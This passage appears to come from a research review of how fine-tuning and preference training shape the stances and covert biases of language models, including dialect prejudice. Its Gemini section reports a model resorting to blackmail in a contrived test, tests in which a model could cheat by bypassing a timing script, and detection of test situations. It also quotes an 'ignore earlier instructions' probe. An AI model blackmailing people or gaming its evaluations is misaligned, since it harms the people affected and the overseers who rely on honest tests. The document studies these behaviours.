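Information is how well the listener can work out the true rating from the remark, and kindness is how good the remark makes the cake sound. Impression is how well the remark conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. A separate number, φ, describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information.

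One study trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on either HH-RLHF, which has human labels, or UltraFeedback, which has ratings from GPT-4. It used DPO or PPO for each pairing of model and dataset, making eight combinations. The weights the models gave to values such as information and kindness changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information and HH-RLHF to more on kindness, but the two models did not converge with either dataset, and Qwen continued to give information more weight than Llama did.

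This difference between Qwen and Llama resembles the gap between reward models, but in the PPO runs it must come from the models' own starting points, because all the runs used the same reward model. That reward model, ArmoRM, is based on Llama 3 and was one of the ten that Christian and colleagues tested. It may have pulled the two models together, since the PPO runs all ended with φ near 0.7, while under DPO Qwen went almost to 1 and Llama stayed more balanced. However, PPO and DPO differ in other ways too.

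Using a reward model with a different origin might avoid shared faults, but such reward models are often less effective for training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports PPO experiments that used 17 reward models to train the same starting model, a version of Tulu 3 8B. Reward models with a different starting point often failed to improve it on tests of ability, even when they scored very well on the benchmark. Some of them came from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, which shares its pretraining with Tulu 3, so a difference in post-training was enough to cause this failure. Developers therefore have a practical reason to build the reward model from the model they are training, which is also the choice most likely to give both the same inherited norms.

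To settle this, researchers would have to train several assistants from one language model, using reward models built on different pretrained models but trained on the same comparisons. They could then compare what the assistants write about careers, families or a friend's disappointing cake. If an assistant trained with a Gemma-based reward model put relationships first more often than one trained with a Llama-based reward model, the difference could only have come through the reward model. Repeating the experiment with several KL penalties would show how much of the difference between the reward models passes to the assistants at each penalty strength.

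## Which training stage changes the values a model expresses

An assistant usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before any reward model scores its answers, so a value that looks like the result of human feedback may have come from the SFT demonstrations. Researchers have to test the model between stages to tell the two apart, and three teams did this in 2025 and 2026. All three found that SFT strongly affected the values a model expressed and that later stages often added little. But in some comparisons, the later stages also had gentler training settings or less relevant data.

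### How demonstrations set a model's stances

*Value Drifts* has the most detailed measurements. The researchers started from four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular points in training, they asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They adapted the questions from prompts by people in 75 countries. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. When two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand, their judgments matched GPT-4o's 92% of the time.

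The demonstrations came from two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated. Developers use both to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions. But after the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 0.38. The same model trained on Alpaca became more supportive of immigration, by 0.15, and hardly more neutral. Each model moved toward the most common stance in its training data. Among the examples related to the 11 topics, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

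The WildChat model reached its peak neutrality after about 9% of training. By then it had already trained on roughly 69,000 conversations, more than the whole of Alpaca.

It is less clear what happened to the base model's stances. The researchers examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals to give an opinion and 38% were balanced discussions. Because a refusal can hide a leaning, the rise in neutral answers is at least as consistent with training hiding inherited norms as with training replacing them.

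### Why ordinary preference data changes so little

The researchers then trained the SFT models on about 61,000 comparisons from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and only requires the preferred answer to be more probable than the rejected one by a fixed margin. They report that the stances set by SFT mostly stayed the same. On abortion, for example, training on UltraFeedback did not change the share of any stance by more than 0.13 with any of the methods.

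Their explanation is that these datasets have a small value gap, meaning the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values. They compared the stances of the two answers in each pair and found very little difference in most pairs. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style. If a rater sees two answers that both favor immigration and picks the clearer one, the label contains no information about immigration.

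To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset with a large gap. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters answered 9,453 prompts twice, once told to support a value and once told to oppose it. Without using human raters, the researchers labeled either all the supporting answers or all the opposing ones as preferred. The table shows the resulting changes for the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat. The UltraFeedback figures appear to come from the same model.

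| Preference data | Stance measured | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Support for immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Artificial pairs favoring support | Support for immigration | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Artificial pairs favoring opposition | Opposition to immigration | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| UltraFeedback | Support for climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Artificial pairs favoring support | Support for climate action | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
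| Artificial pairs favoring opposition | Opposition to climate action | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

The DPO column strongly supports the explanation. DPO hardly moved these stances with ordinary data but moved them a lot with the artificial pairs. On abortion, the pairs favoring opposition raised opposition by 0.90, so fewer than about one answer in ten had opposed it before. Pairs favoring support raised support by 0.84. The neutral stance from SFT therefore did not keep DPO from moving the model far in either direction. On the death penalty, opposition rose by 0.81. The researchers say DPO shifts a model only partway when the preferred stance conflicts with what SFT taught, which fits the immigration results better than those for abortion or the death penalty.

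The datasets differ in topic as well as in value gap. The artificial prompts all concerned the 11 topics, whereas UltraFeedback covers the wide range of things people ask assistants about. DPO may have had a weak effect with UltraFeedback partly because so few of its comparisons involved immigration or abortion.

The PPO and SimPO results don't fit this explanation. Both methods raised support for immigration and climate action more with UltraFeedback than with the artificial pairs that favored support. One possible reason is that UltraFeedback is more than six times as large, so training on it took many more steps. The researchers also set DPO's learning rate 20 times as high as the rate for PPO and SimPO, so those two methods took much smaller steps. These settings are common for each method, so the results are a fair guide to what developers can expect from typical runs, but they are weak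 evidence about whether PPO is inherently more conservative than DPO.

The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty. But PPO had a large effect on a model trained on Alpaca instead of WildChat. With pairs favoring opposition, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. (The appendix prints identical changes for an Alpaca-trained Llama model and an Alpaca-trained Qwen model, so one set is probably a copying error.) All the models used the same standard penalty setting, so it can't explain the difference between them. A more likely cause is that a WildChat model nearly always declines to take sides, which gives PPO few opposing answers to reward. An Alpaca model takes sides more often, so it may give PPO more of them.

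The results on racism suggest a problem with the measurements. When the researchers used DPO to favor answers opposing racism, the share of the Llama model's answers that GPT-4o classified as supporting it rose by 0.18, more than the share classified as opposing it did. GPT-4o classified answers by whether they supported "the given topic of racism", so it may have counted support for measures against racism as support for the topic. The problem is probably smaller for topics such as immigration, where the meaning of support is clearer.

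### The meaning of β in DPO

*Value Drifts* also says that a smaller β, the constant in DPO's loss, keeps the model closer to the reference model, and that tests with several values, plotted in the appendix, confirm this. This contradicts the usual reading of β, the paper's own description of β in PPO, and the formula for the optimum, in which a smaller β amplifies the effect of the feedback.

Either pattern is possible in a short training run. When DPO starts, the model and the reference model are identical, and the loss changes with the model's parameters as follows, where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one:

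gradient of loss = −(β/2) · gradient of [log π(w) − log π(l)]

A smaller β therefore makes the first gradients smaller. With the simplest training algorithms, the model would then change less per step, and if training stopped soon enough, it would end up closer to the reference model.

But a smaller β also lets the model move much further before the gradient shrinks. At β = 0.5, the multiplier in front of the gradient falls to a tenth of its initial size once the log-odds of the preferred answer have risen by about 5.9. At β = 0.1, the value in the main experiments, that takes a rise of about 29. The researchers used the Adam optimizer for SFT and PPO. Adam mostly cancels differences in the overall size of the gradient, so if they also used it for DPO, only this second effect would matter much. The passage is therefore probably a mistake, and the usual reading is the better guide for setting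 β.

### Removing a leaning the model already has

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training can undo a model's existing leaning. They used multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, choosing those where two groups of Americans had different majority answers. One set of questions divided Democrats from Republicans, another people with different levels of education, and a third evangelical Protestants from everyone else. The team produced 25 rewordings of each training question and paired them with the two groups' answers in eleven proportions, from 0% to 100% of the first group's answers.

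The study used base versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All went through SFT first. Some then went through DPO, GRPO or both, in either order, which makes five training sequences. The labels came from survey majorities, not from raters comparing answers, and in GRPO a program rewarded answers that matched the chosen group's.

An agreement score shows which group's answers a model matches more often. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, matching the Democratic majority on 84, the Republican majority on 12 and neither on four. Its agreement score is 84/(84 + 12), or 0.875. A score of 0.5 would mean that it matched both parties equally often. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic, the amplification score is 0.875 − 0.7, or 0.175. A positive amplification score means that the model is more one-sided than its data.

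On the questions that the training data covered, all five sequences amplified the imbalance on average. SFT alone had average scores of 0.13 to 0.17 across models and pairs of groups, where the highest possible average is 0.25. SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO amplified the imbalance least, with averages between almost zero and 0.08. On survey questions that the training data didn't cover, the models still moved toward the more common group, but usually by less than the imbalance in the data.

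Part of this amplification comes from how the score counts answers. Liu and colleagues record only a model's most probable answer, so a model that matched its data perfectly by giving the Democratic answer a 70% probability on every question would get an agreement score of 1. When they used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell for every sequence, most for SFT, but it didn't disappear. Having models write out their reasoning before answering brought agreement much closer to the proportions in the data.

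To study how a partisan lean can be removed, the researchers used SFT to create eleven versions of the Llama model, which sided with Democrats between 0% and 99% of the time. They then trained each version further on every mixture of Democratic and Republican answers. A second round of SFT restored equal agreement with the two parties in all eleven versions when 40% to 60% of the new answers were Democratic. With DPO, balanced data left the models close to where they started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of answers from the other party to reach equal agreement.

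The mathematics of the two methods predicts this difference. For a question with two possible answers, A and B, the optimum for each method is:

- SFT: odds of B = (share of B) / (share of A)
- DPO: odds of B = (starting odds of B) × [(share of B) / (share of A)]^(1/β)

The shares are the proportions of examples or comparisons that favor each answer. The SFT formula doesn't include the starting odds. The DPO formula does, but evenly split comparisons multiply them by one, which leaves any leaning unchanged. At the team's β of 0.1, a model with starting odds of 99 to 1 against the Democratic answer would reach even odds if 61% of comparisons favored that answer. Evenly divided raters likewise left the odds in Todd's story unchanged, but evenly divided demonstrations would make them even.

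Sequences with GRPO were less predictable. Some starting models never reached equal agreement, even when GRPO rewarded only the other party's answers. The table shows how many of the eleven versions of each model did not reach equal agreement.

| Training sequence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then SFT again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, then DPO or GRPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
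| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

GRPO's failures probably came from a lack of variety in the sampled answers. A KL penalty can't be responsible, because Liu and colleagues set it to zero. GRPO learns almost nothing from a question when all eight sampled answers choose the same option. The team also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes rare answers rarer. An option with a probability of 1% before the temperature is applied would appear in about one group of eight in 90. At 0.01%, it would appear in about one group in 65,000, while training on the party questions involved only about 7,500 groups. DPO tends to make models more confident in their answers, which would explain why GRPO had so much trouble after it.

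Reversing the model's leaning was also harder in the three-stage sequences, such as SFT followed by DPO and GRPO, because the first two stages both used the original one-sided mixture and only the last was meant to reverse it. A second round of SFT had to reverse the effect of only one earlier stage. Its learning rate was also 40 times as high as DPO's or GRPO's, the same ratio as between SFT and PPO in *Value Drifts*.

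Models that agree equally with Democrats and Republicans overall can still answer individual questions differently. After SFT on balanced data, the models showed little preference for either party's answer on each question, so they had learned that the questions are contested. After SFT, DPO and GRPO on balanced data, the models had not learned this and firmly favored the Democratic answer on about half of the questions and the Republican answer on the rest.

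### Traces of an earlier leaning

Liu and colleagues also looked for signs that a leaning remained after later training reversed it. They took Llama models that had first learned Republican answers and then Democratic ones, and briefly trained them on Republican answers again. In the two-stage sequences, 37% of the Democratic answers flipped to Republican, compared with 26% in models that had leaned Democratic from the start. In the three-stage sequences, the figures were 83% and 28%. The old leaning was easier to bring back than a new one was to teach, as one would expect if later training had covered it up instead of erasing it.

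Models that had once leaned Republican relearned that leaning faster, but instructions were less effective at bringing it back. When a prompt told the two-stage models to ignore earlier instructions and pick the Republican answer, only 2% of answers flipped in the models that had once leaned Republican, compared with 14% in those that had always leaned Democratic. The rate was highest, at 39%, in models that had been neutral after the first stage and acquired their leaning later.

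In both studies, though, the leaning that preference training had to overcome came from SFT. *Value Drifts* sets aside what pretraining contributes. Liu and colleagues couldn't score their base models because, before SFT, those models chose the first option on about 95% or more of the questions. Training on a few thousand reworded survey questions is a poor substitute for the repetition of a norm across much of the internet. A norm learned in pretraining might be harder to remove, or it might be just as easy to override on the questions that preference training covers.

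### Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a simpler comparison with much larger models. The team applied only Gemini's normal SFT to the base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

Some tests presented the models with dilemmas and recorded how often they made the wrong choice or identified the situation as a test. Others measured how often the models complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones that looked harmful. In another, a model had to make a program run faster and could cheat, for instance by bypassing the script that timed it. The team also ran 50,000 anonymized user prompts through the models and checked the answers for unwanted behaviors. The SFT-only models and the production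 models gave very similar results across these tests, which surprised the team.

This is the best evidence that the pattern extends beyond small research models, but it covers only one model family, and the researchers warn against assuming that it applies to others or to future versions of Gemini. Other language models scored most of the behavior, and the team thinks that many of the behaviors they flagged on the user prompts were false alarms, which would make any two models look alike. The comparison also treats all training after SFT as one stage, so it doesn't separate training on human preferences from training on mathematics and code, which is unlikely to change a model's ethics much.

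The experiment also doesn't show how much SFT changed. The team credits pretraining and SFT together, because a base model can't take most of these tests. The demonstrations may have taught Gemini when to refuse, or they may mainly have brought out an assistant character it had already learned from text.

### Why removing bad examples often fails

In a follow-up, the team at Google DeepMind reports that deleting demonstrations of an unwanted behavior from the SFT data is often a surprisingly poor way to prevent it. The team studied three behaviors of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT. The model expressed distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario.

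To trace these habits, the researchers trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on different sets of answers to the same 10,000 prompts, which they took from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model without these habits. With answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model still expressed doubt about the date and resorted to blackmail. With the answers from Olmo's training data, which two other models had written, both habits largely went away. Distress, however, declined with the change of prompts and depended little on which model wrote the answers.

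Training on Olmo's answers changed Gemini Flash's disposition to blackmail, not just its grasp of the situation. Olmo itself almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so a difference in ability could have explained the result. But Gemini Flash trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions did, and it was the least likely of them to take the opportunity after noticing it.

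The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest made the model doubt the date. Using Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the habit, but deleting the 734 prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to the rest did not. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

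One explanation comes from the persona selection model. Under Bayes' rule, deleting an example that favors a certain character removes only that piece of evidence, and thousands of other answers still favor the same character. Replacing the example with an answer that this character would not give adds evidence against that character. A more ordinary explanation is that the remaining data contain milder versions of the habit, too faint for a filter to catch. The researchers can't yet say which is right. But they doubt the simplest character-based account, in which the model learns that it is Gemini and takes on everything associated with Gemini, because the three habits responded so differently to the same changes.

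Changing a norm through human feedback may require examples that oppose it, not just the absence of examples that support it. Preference data can supply opposing examples because each comparison marks one answer as worse than another. But the tests with artificial pairs showed that this helps only when the two answers differ in the norm that developers want to change.

### Feedback passed on through demonstrations

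These experiments also complicate the claim that SFT matters more than feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been trained with reinforcement learning before it wrote answers for Gemini Flash to imitate. Researchers at Google DeepMind point out that once a developer has given one model a behavior, for example through reinforcement learning, it is easier to pass that behavior on to later models through SFT. Similarly, the refusals in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, so the neutrality that Llama learned from WildChat may be an indirect result of that feedback.

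Demonstrations can pass on values even when their content is unrelated to values, just as number sequences passed on misalignment. Liu and colleagues had Llama models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets: puzzles about what a sentence refers to, general knowledge exam questions, and school mathematics problems. They then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers. On average, the smaller models leaned in the same direction as the Llama models that produced the answers. This happened with each of the three question sets, including mathematics, and the leaning also appeared on survey questions that those Llama models had never been trained on. The effect was weakest in Qwen.

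In 2026, a model trained only with SFT is rarely free of the influence of human feedback, because its demonstrations usually come from an earlier model trained on human ratings. An experiment that applies only SFT to a base model may therefore measure the effects of those ratings along with the effects of the demonstrations. InstructGPT separated SFT from feedback more cleanly because people wrote its demonstrations.

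## Whether feedback changes indirect bias as well as stated opinion

The experiments on training stages mostly asked models about subjects by name, such as immigration or the death penalty. To detect covert bias, researchers need a cue that suggests a group without naming it, and dialect is one of the best.

### How matched-guise probing works

Sociolinguists have used the matched-guise test since 1960. Listeners hear the same content in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' characters. Because the content is the same, differences in the judgments reflect attitudes toward the people who speak that way.

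In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the test to language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and paired them with translations into Standard American English (SAE). One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into prompts such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to adjectives like "lazy" and "brilliant". The prompts never mentioned race.

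The association score of an adjective is the average log ratio of its probabilities after the two versions of each tweet:

score = (1/n) Σ log[ P(adjective | AAE version) / P(adjective | SAE version) ]

Here n is the number of pairs. Suppose there are only two. After the first tweet, a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% for the AAE version and 0.2% for the SAE version. After the second, the probabilities are 0.3% and 0.25%. The logarithms of the two ratios are 0.69 and 0.18, so the score is their average, 0.44, which means "lazy" is typically about one and a half times as likely after AAE. A score of zero would mean the dialect made no difference. Because the formula compares each adjective only with itself, a word doesn't score higher just for being common.

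The team averaged the scores over several prompts to reduce the effect of wording. They also repeated the test with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. These tweets differ in topic as well as grammar, so the comparison isolates dialect less well, but it is closer to what happens when an employer's software reads two applicants' posts. The results were similar, and the main figures combine both tests.

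### What the dialect test found

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained on human feedback. When the prompt named race, the five adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The five it associated most strongly with speakers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

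The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The models' associations with African American English were closest to the 1933 answers but even less favorable. When prompts mentioned Black people explicitly, the models' associations were closest to the 2012 answers.

The dialect also affected the jobs and verdicts that models chose. Professor, psychologist and economist were among the jobs least associated with AAE, while cook, soldier and guard were among the most. The association scores explained about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige. In imaginary trials where an unrelated tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in AAE and 62.1% of those who wrote in SAE. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of AAE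 writers and 22.8% of SAE writers.

The researchers tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text containing random errors, and found that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not adequately explain the results. Single features of AAE, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to bring out the stereotypes.

To study the effect of feedback, the team compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. They measured the strength of a stereotype by taking the average score of the adjectives that people chose for Black Americans in 1933 and subtracting the average score of other adjectives. They also averaged people's favorability ratings of each model's top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2.

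| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype strength, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Stereotype strength, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favorability, race named | −0.221 | 1.047 |
| Favorability, dialect only | −1.146 | −1.029 |

(The journal article omits the minus sign from −0.221. The team's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), includes it, and it fits the reported statistics better.)

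The two stereotypes were about equally strong in GPT-3, but only the one measured by naming race was weaker in GPT-3.5. The covert one rose from 0.153 to 0.187, which was not a statistically significant change, although according to the article's discussion, models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice. The data make a large improvement unlikely. If we treat the nine prompts as independent, the reported averages and spreads rule out a reduction of more than about a sixth at the 95% confidence level.

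Resnik's view predicts this pattern, but comparing finished models can't establish that feedback caused it. GPT-3.5 had also learned from demonstrations, and outsiders can't check what else OpenAI changed between the two models.

### Training models to isolate the effect of feedback

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided this problem by training models themselves and testing them before and after. They started with the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and mostly used HH-RLHF, which has human labels. They trained Llama with three methods:

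- DPO
- ORPO, which raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without using a reference model
- RLOO, which samples several answers and compares each one's reward with the average of the others

The next table gives the scores for Llama, with Meta's post-trained version for comparison. The dialect gap is the average score of unfavorable traits minus that of favorable ones, so a positive gap means the model links AAE more with unfavorable traits than with favorable ones. The last column gives the same gap for prompts that named race.

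| Version of Llama 3 8B | Unfavorable traits, dialect | Favorable traits, dialect | Dialect gap | Gap with race named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| After DPO | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| After ORPO | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| After RLOO | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Meta's Instruct version | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Barnhart and colleagues conclude that overt associations are easier to change than covert ones. DPO shifted the average trait score by −0.365 when the prompt named race, compared with 0.175 for the paired tweets and −0.026 for the unrelated ones. But a larger shift isn't necessarily an improvement, because DPO weakened the association of Black people with good traits as well as bad ones, and the gap between the two grew. Only ORPO reversed the gap. The overt scores are noisy because they rest on a handful of labels, such as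 "Black" and "Caucasian", instead of thousands of tweets.

The dialect gap grew with all three methods. DPO also increased the corresponding gap between low- and high-prestige jobs from 0.10 to 0.43. The general pattern held with longer training and with two other preference datasets. This experiment supports the claim that ordinary preference data doesn't remove dialect prejudice, but it doesn't reproduce GPT-4's contrast between dialect prejudice and praise for Black people when the prompt named them.

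One reason may be that the training was weak. The researchers had two reward models score 1,000 answers from each version. DPO raised Llama's scores only about a quarter of the way from the base model's to those of Meta's version. One reward model scored the answers slightly lower after ORPO and RLOO, and both scored Mistral's answers lower after DPO. Training that hardly improves a model's ordinary answers is a poor test of whether feedback can change its biases. The team also used LoRA instead of training all the weights, and they note that full training might affect biases more.

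They also report that supervised fine-tuning before DPO "calcifies" a model's biases. After SFT on 100,000 examples, DPO shifted the average trait score for the paired tweets by 0.053, compared with 0.175 without SFT, and the score with race named by −0.032, compared with −0.365. This resembles the finding in *Value Drifts* that preference training often adds little to the stances set by SFT. But the run with SFT also used a different optimizer and batches twice as large, which halved the number of DPO updates for the same amount of data. The Mistral run differed in the same ways, and Mistral's associations also changed less than Llama's. SFT may make associations harder to change, but this comparison doesn't establish it.

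In another run, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to translate about 75,000 HH-RLHF samples into AAE, then trained Llama on them with DPO. This time the covert scores moved more than the overt ones. The average trait score rose by 0.157 for the paired tweets and 0.257 for the unrelated ones, but by only 0.007 when the prompt named race. Feedback can therefore change a model's associations with a dialect when the training text contains that dialect.

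A rise in the average score means that the models linked traits in general more strongly with AAE, perhaps because training had exposed them to more of the dialect. It doesn't show that training made the models fairer. The translated data also didn't train the models to treat the two dialects alike, because both answers in each comparison were in AAE and the raters had chosen between the originals for other reasons.

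### Tests that use word associations

Dialect is only one way to test for a bias without asking about it. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. Their version gives a model a list of words and asks it to write one of two names or labels next to each. For a test of gender, the names might be Julia and Ben, and the list might mix words about weddings with words about offices. The score is

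bias = share of wedding words given to Julia + share of office words given to Ben − 1

If Julia gets three of the seven wedding words and Ben six of the seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. The maximum is 1, and an even split gives zero.

GPT-4 did very well on direct tests of bias. When a question about two people didn't contain enough information to answer, 98% of its responses pointed this out instead of relying on a stereotype. But when given a list of eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, it wrote "white" next to every pleasant word and "black" next to every unpleasant one. Across eight finished assistants, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Training had apparently made the models careful with decisions about people but not with word lists, since they refused about a fifth of the decisions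 in a related test and never refused the lists.

However, "black" and "white" are also colors, and many English phrases unrelated to race link darkness with bad things. In the word tests, the strongest racial associations involved words such as "black" and "dark". African names produced weaker associations, and Asian and Hispanic names produced none.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with Meta's post-trained version. Direct prompts asked whether the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Indirect prompts asked the model to pair the words on its own. Post-training reduced biased answers to the direct prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%, but increased biased pairings from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral.

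Part of this change may come from learning to follow instructions. A base model that often answers at random will score near 50% on both tests, whatever associations it has learned. Post-training could therefore have made an existing association visible instead of strengthening it.

Sun and colleagues' explanation is that post-training made the model less likely to associate "black" and "white" with race. They think a model's safeguards don't take effect unless it represents the words as racial. When they replaced those words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model made biased matches only 38.5% of the time. When they kept the words and added a phrase indicating that they were colors, the figure was 93.6%, nearly the same as without the phrase. In the smaller 8B model, they copied the internal activity for "black" and "white" into a prompt asking whether a word referred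 to race or color. Activity from the base model pointed about equally to both, while activity from the post-trained model pointed to color.

To test this, the researchers replaced the 8B model's activity for "black" and "white" with activity from a prompt that was clearly about race. Biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They then fine-tuned the model on 431 question-and-answer pairs in which the two words referred to race, and the rate fell to 42.4%. Agreement with biased statements fell too. However, some fine-tuned versions failed to give a clear answer to about 17% of a set of questions that the original model almost always answered clearly. When the training changed only the earlier layers, this happened less than 4% of the time.

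If the post-trained model mostly reads "black" as a color, its word associations are weaker evidence of racial prejudice than Hofmann's dialect results. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable test of possible offense, but it doesn't show what the model has learned about Black people. Still, fine-tuning on a few hundred examples greatly changed an association that Meta's much larger post-training had left at nearly 100%.

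### Newer models and reasoning

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word association test on newer models, using 15 of the stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias. It compared models that answered directly with models that reasoned in writing first.

| Models | Average bias, direct answer | Average bias, after reasoning |
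|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

All four direct-answer models still showed the associations, so newer post-training had not eliminated them. But measured bias was about two thirds lower with reasoning in the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Apsel and Jones compared two different OpenAI models, so part of that difference may have another cause, but for Claude they only switched reasoning on.

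Reasoning did not weaken associations between neutral words and the good or bad words they tend to appear with. "Cause", for example, often comes before words like "damage", while "restore" often comes before words like "peace". Among the stereotypes, reasoning had the largest effect on links between race and guilt, and almost none on links between skin tone and good or bad words. This fits Sun's explanation, because reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice that a word list is about race, but terms for skin tone such as "dark" and "light" have many other meanings.

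If the same were true of dialect, which Apsel and Jones did not test, asking a model to reason about a speaker before choosing a job for them might reduce the bias. It could also make the bias worse, since a model that identifies a dialect may not recognize prejudice against it.

### Whether associations predict decisions

These biases matter most if they affect how models treat people. Bai and colleagues tested this by having models write short profiles of two people and then divide two roles between them. GPT-4 tended to assign Ben to lead a management workshop and Julia a wedding workshop. It also tended to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary job and a white candidate for an executive job. The decisions showed bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word associations did. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang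 and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the word test predicted these decisions better than measures based on models' internal representations of words.

Some of the decisions are so similar to the word test that a correlation is hardly surprising. In one, the model decides which of two preschoolers, one Black and one white, should draw the word "painful" and which "joyful". Larger models also had stronger word associations but not more biased decisions, so the correlation doesn't hold in every respect. And when GPT-4 answered 70 yes-or-no questions about individual people, it treated different groups almost alike. The bias appeared mainly when the model had to compare two people and had little other information about them.

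Earlier work also doubted such links. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) cites a paper titled *Intrinsic bias metrics do not correlate with application bias*.

The dialect experiments measured decisions more directly, but under conditions that favored finding a bias. A tweet about a bad dream is no evidence of guilt, so a model forced to choose a verdict can rely only on its associations with the speaker. Hofmann and colleagues left out other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect. In a real case, strong evidence might greatly shrink a difference of five to seven percentage points. But many hiring decisions are between similarly qualified candidates, where a small bias could decide the result.

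### Feedback that was never aimed at dialect

Preference data that contains nothing about dialect is unlikely to make a model treat dialects equally. Hofmann and colleagues note that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would train a model to do so, and suggest that developers have worked on overt racism because they know about it. Barnhart and colleagues likewise say they had no reason to expect their data to remove covert bias completely. The two answers in a pair have to differ in the relevant norm for feedback to change it, as with the political stances that ordinary comparisons barely moved.

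Dialect prejudice is also hard for raters to notice, because a rater normally sees two answers to one prompt, while unequal treatment is a difference between answers to two prompts. If a model suggests a job as a cook to someone who writes in AAE, the rater can't tell that it would have suggested a job as an economist to someone who wrote the same thing in SAE. Each answer may look reasonable by itself, so even careful raters who reject every prejudiced answer they notice could leave this prejudice in place.

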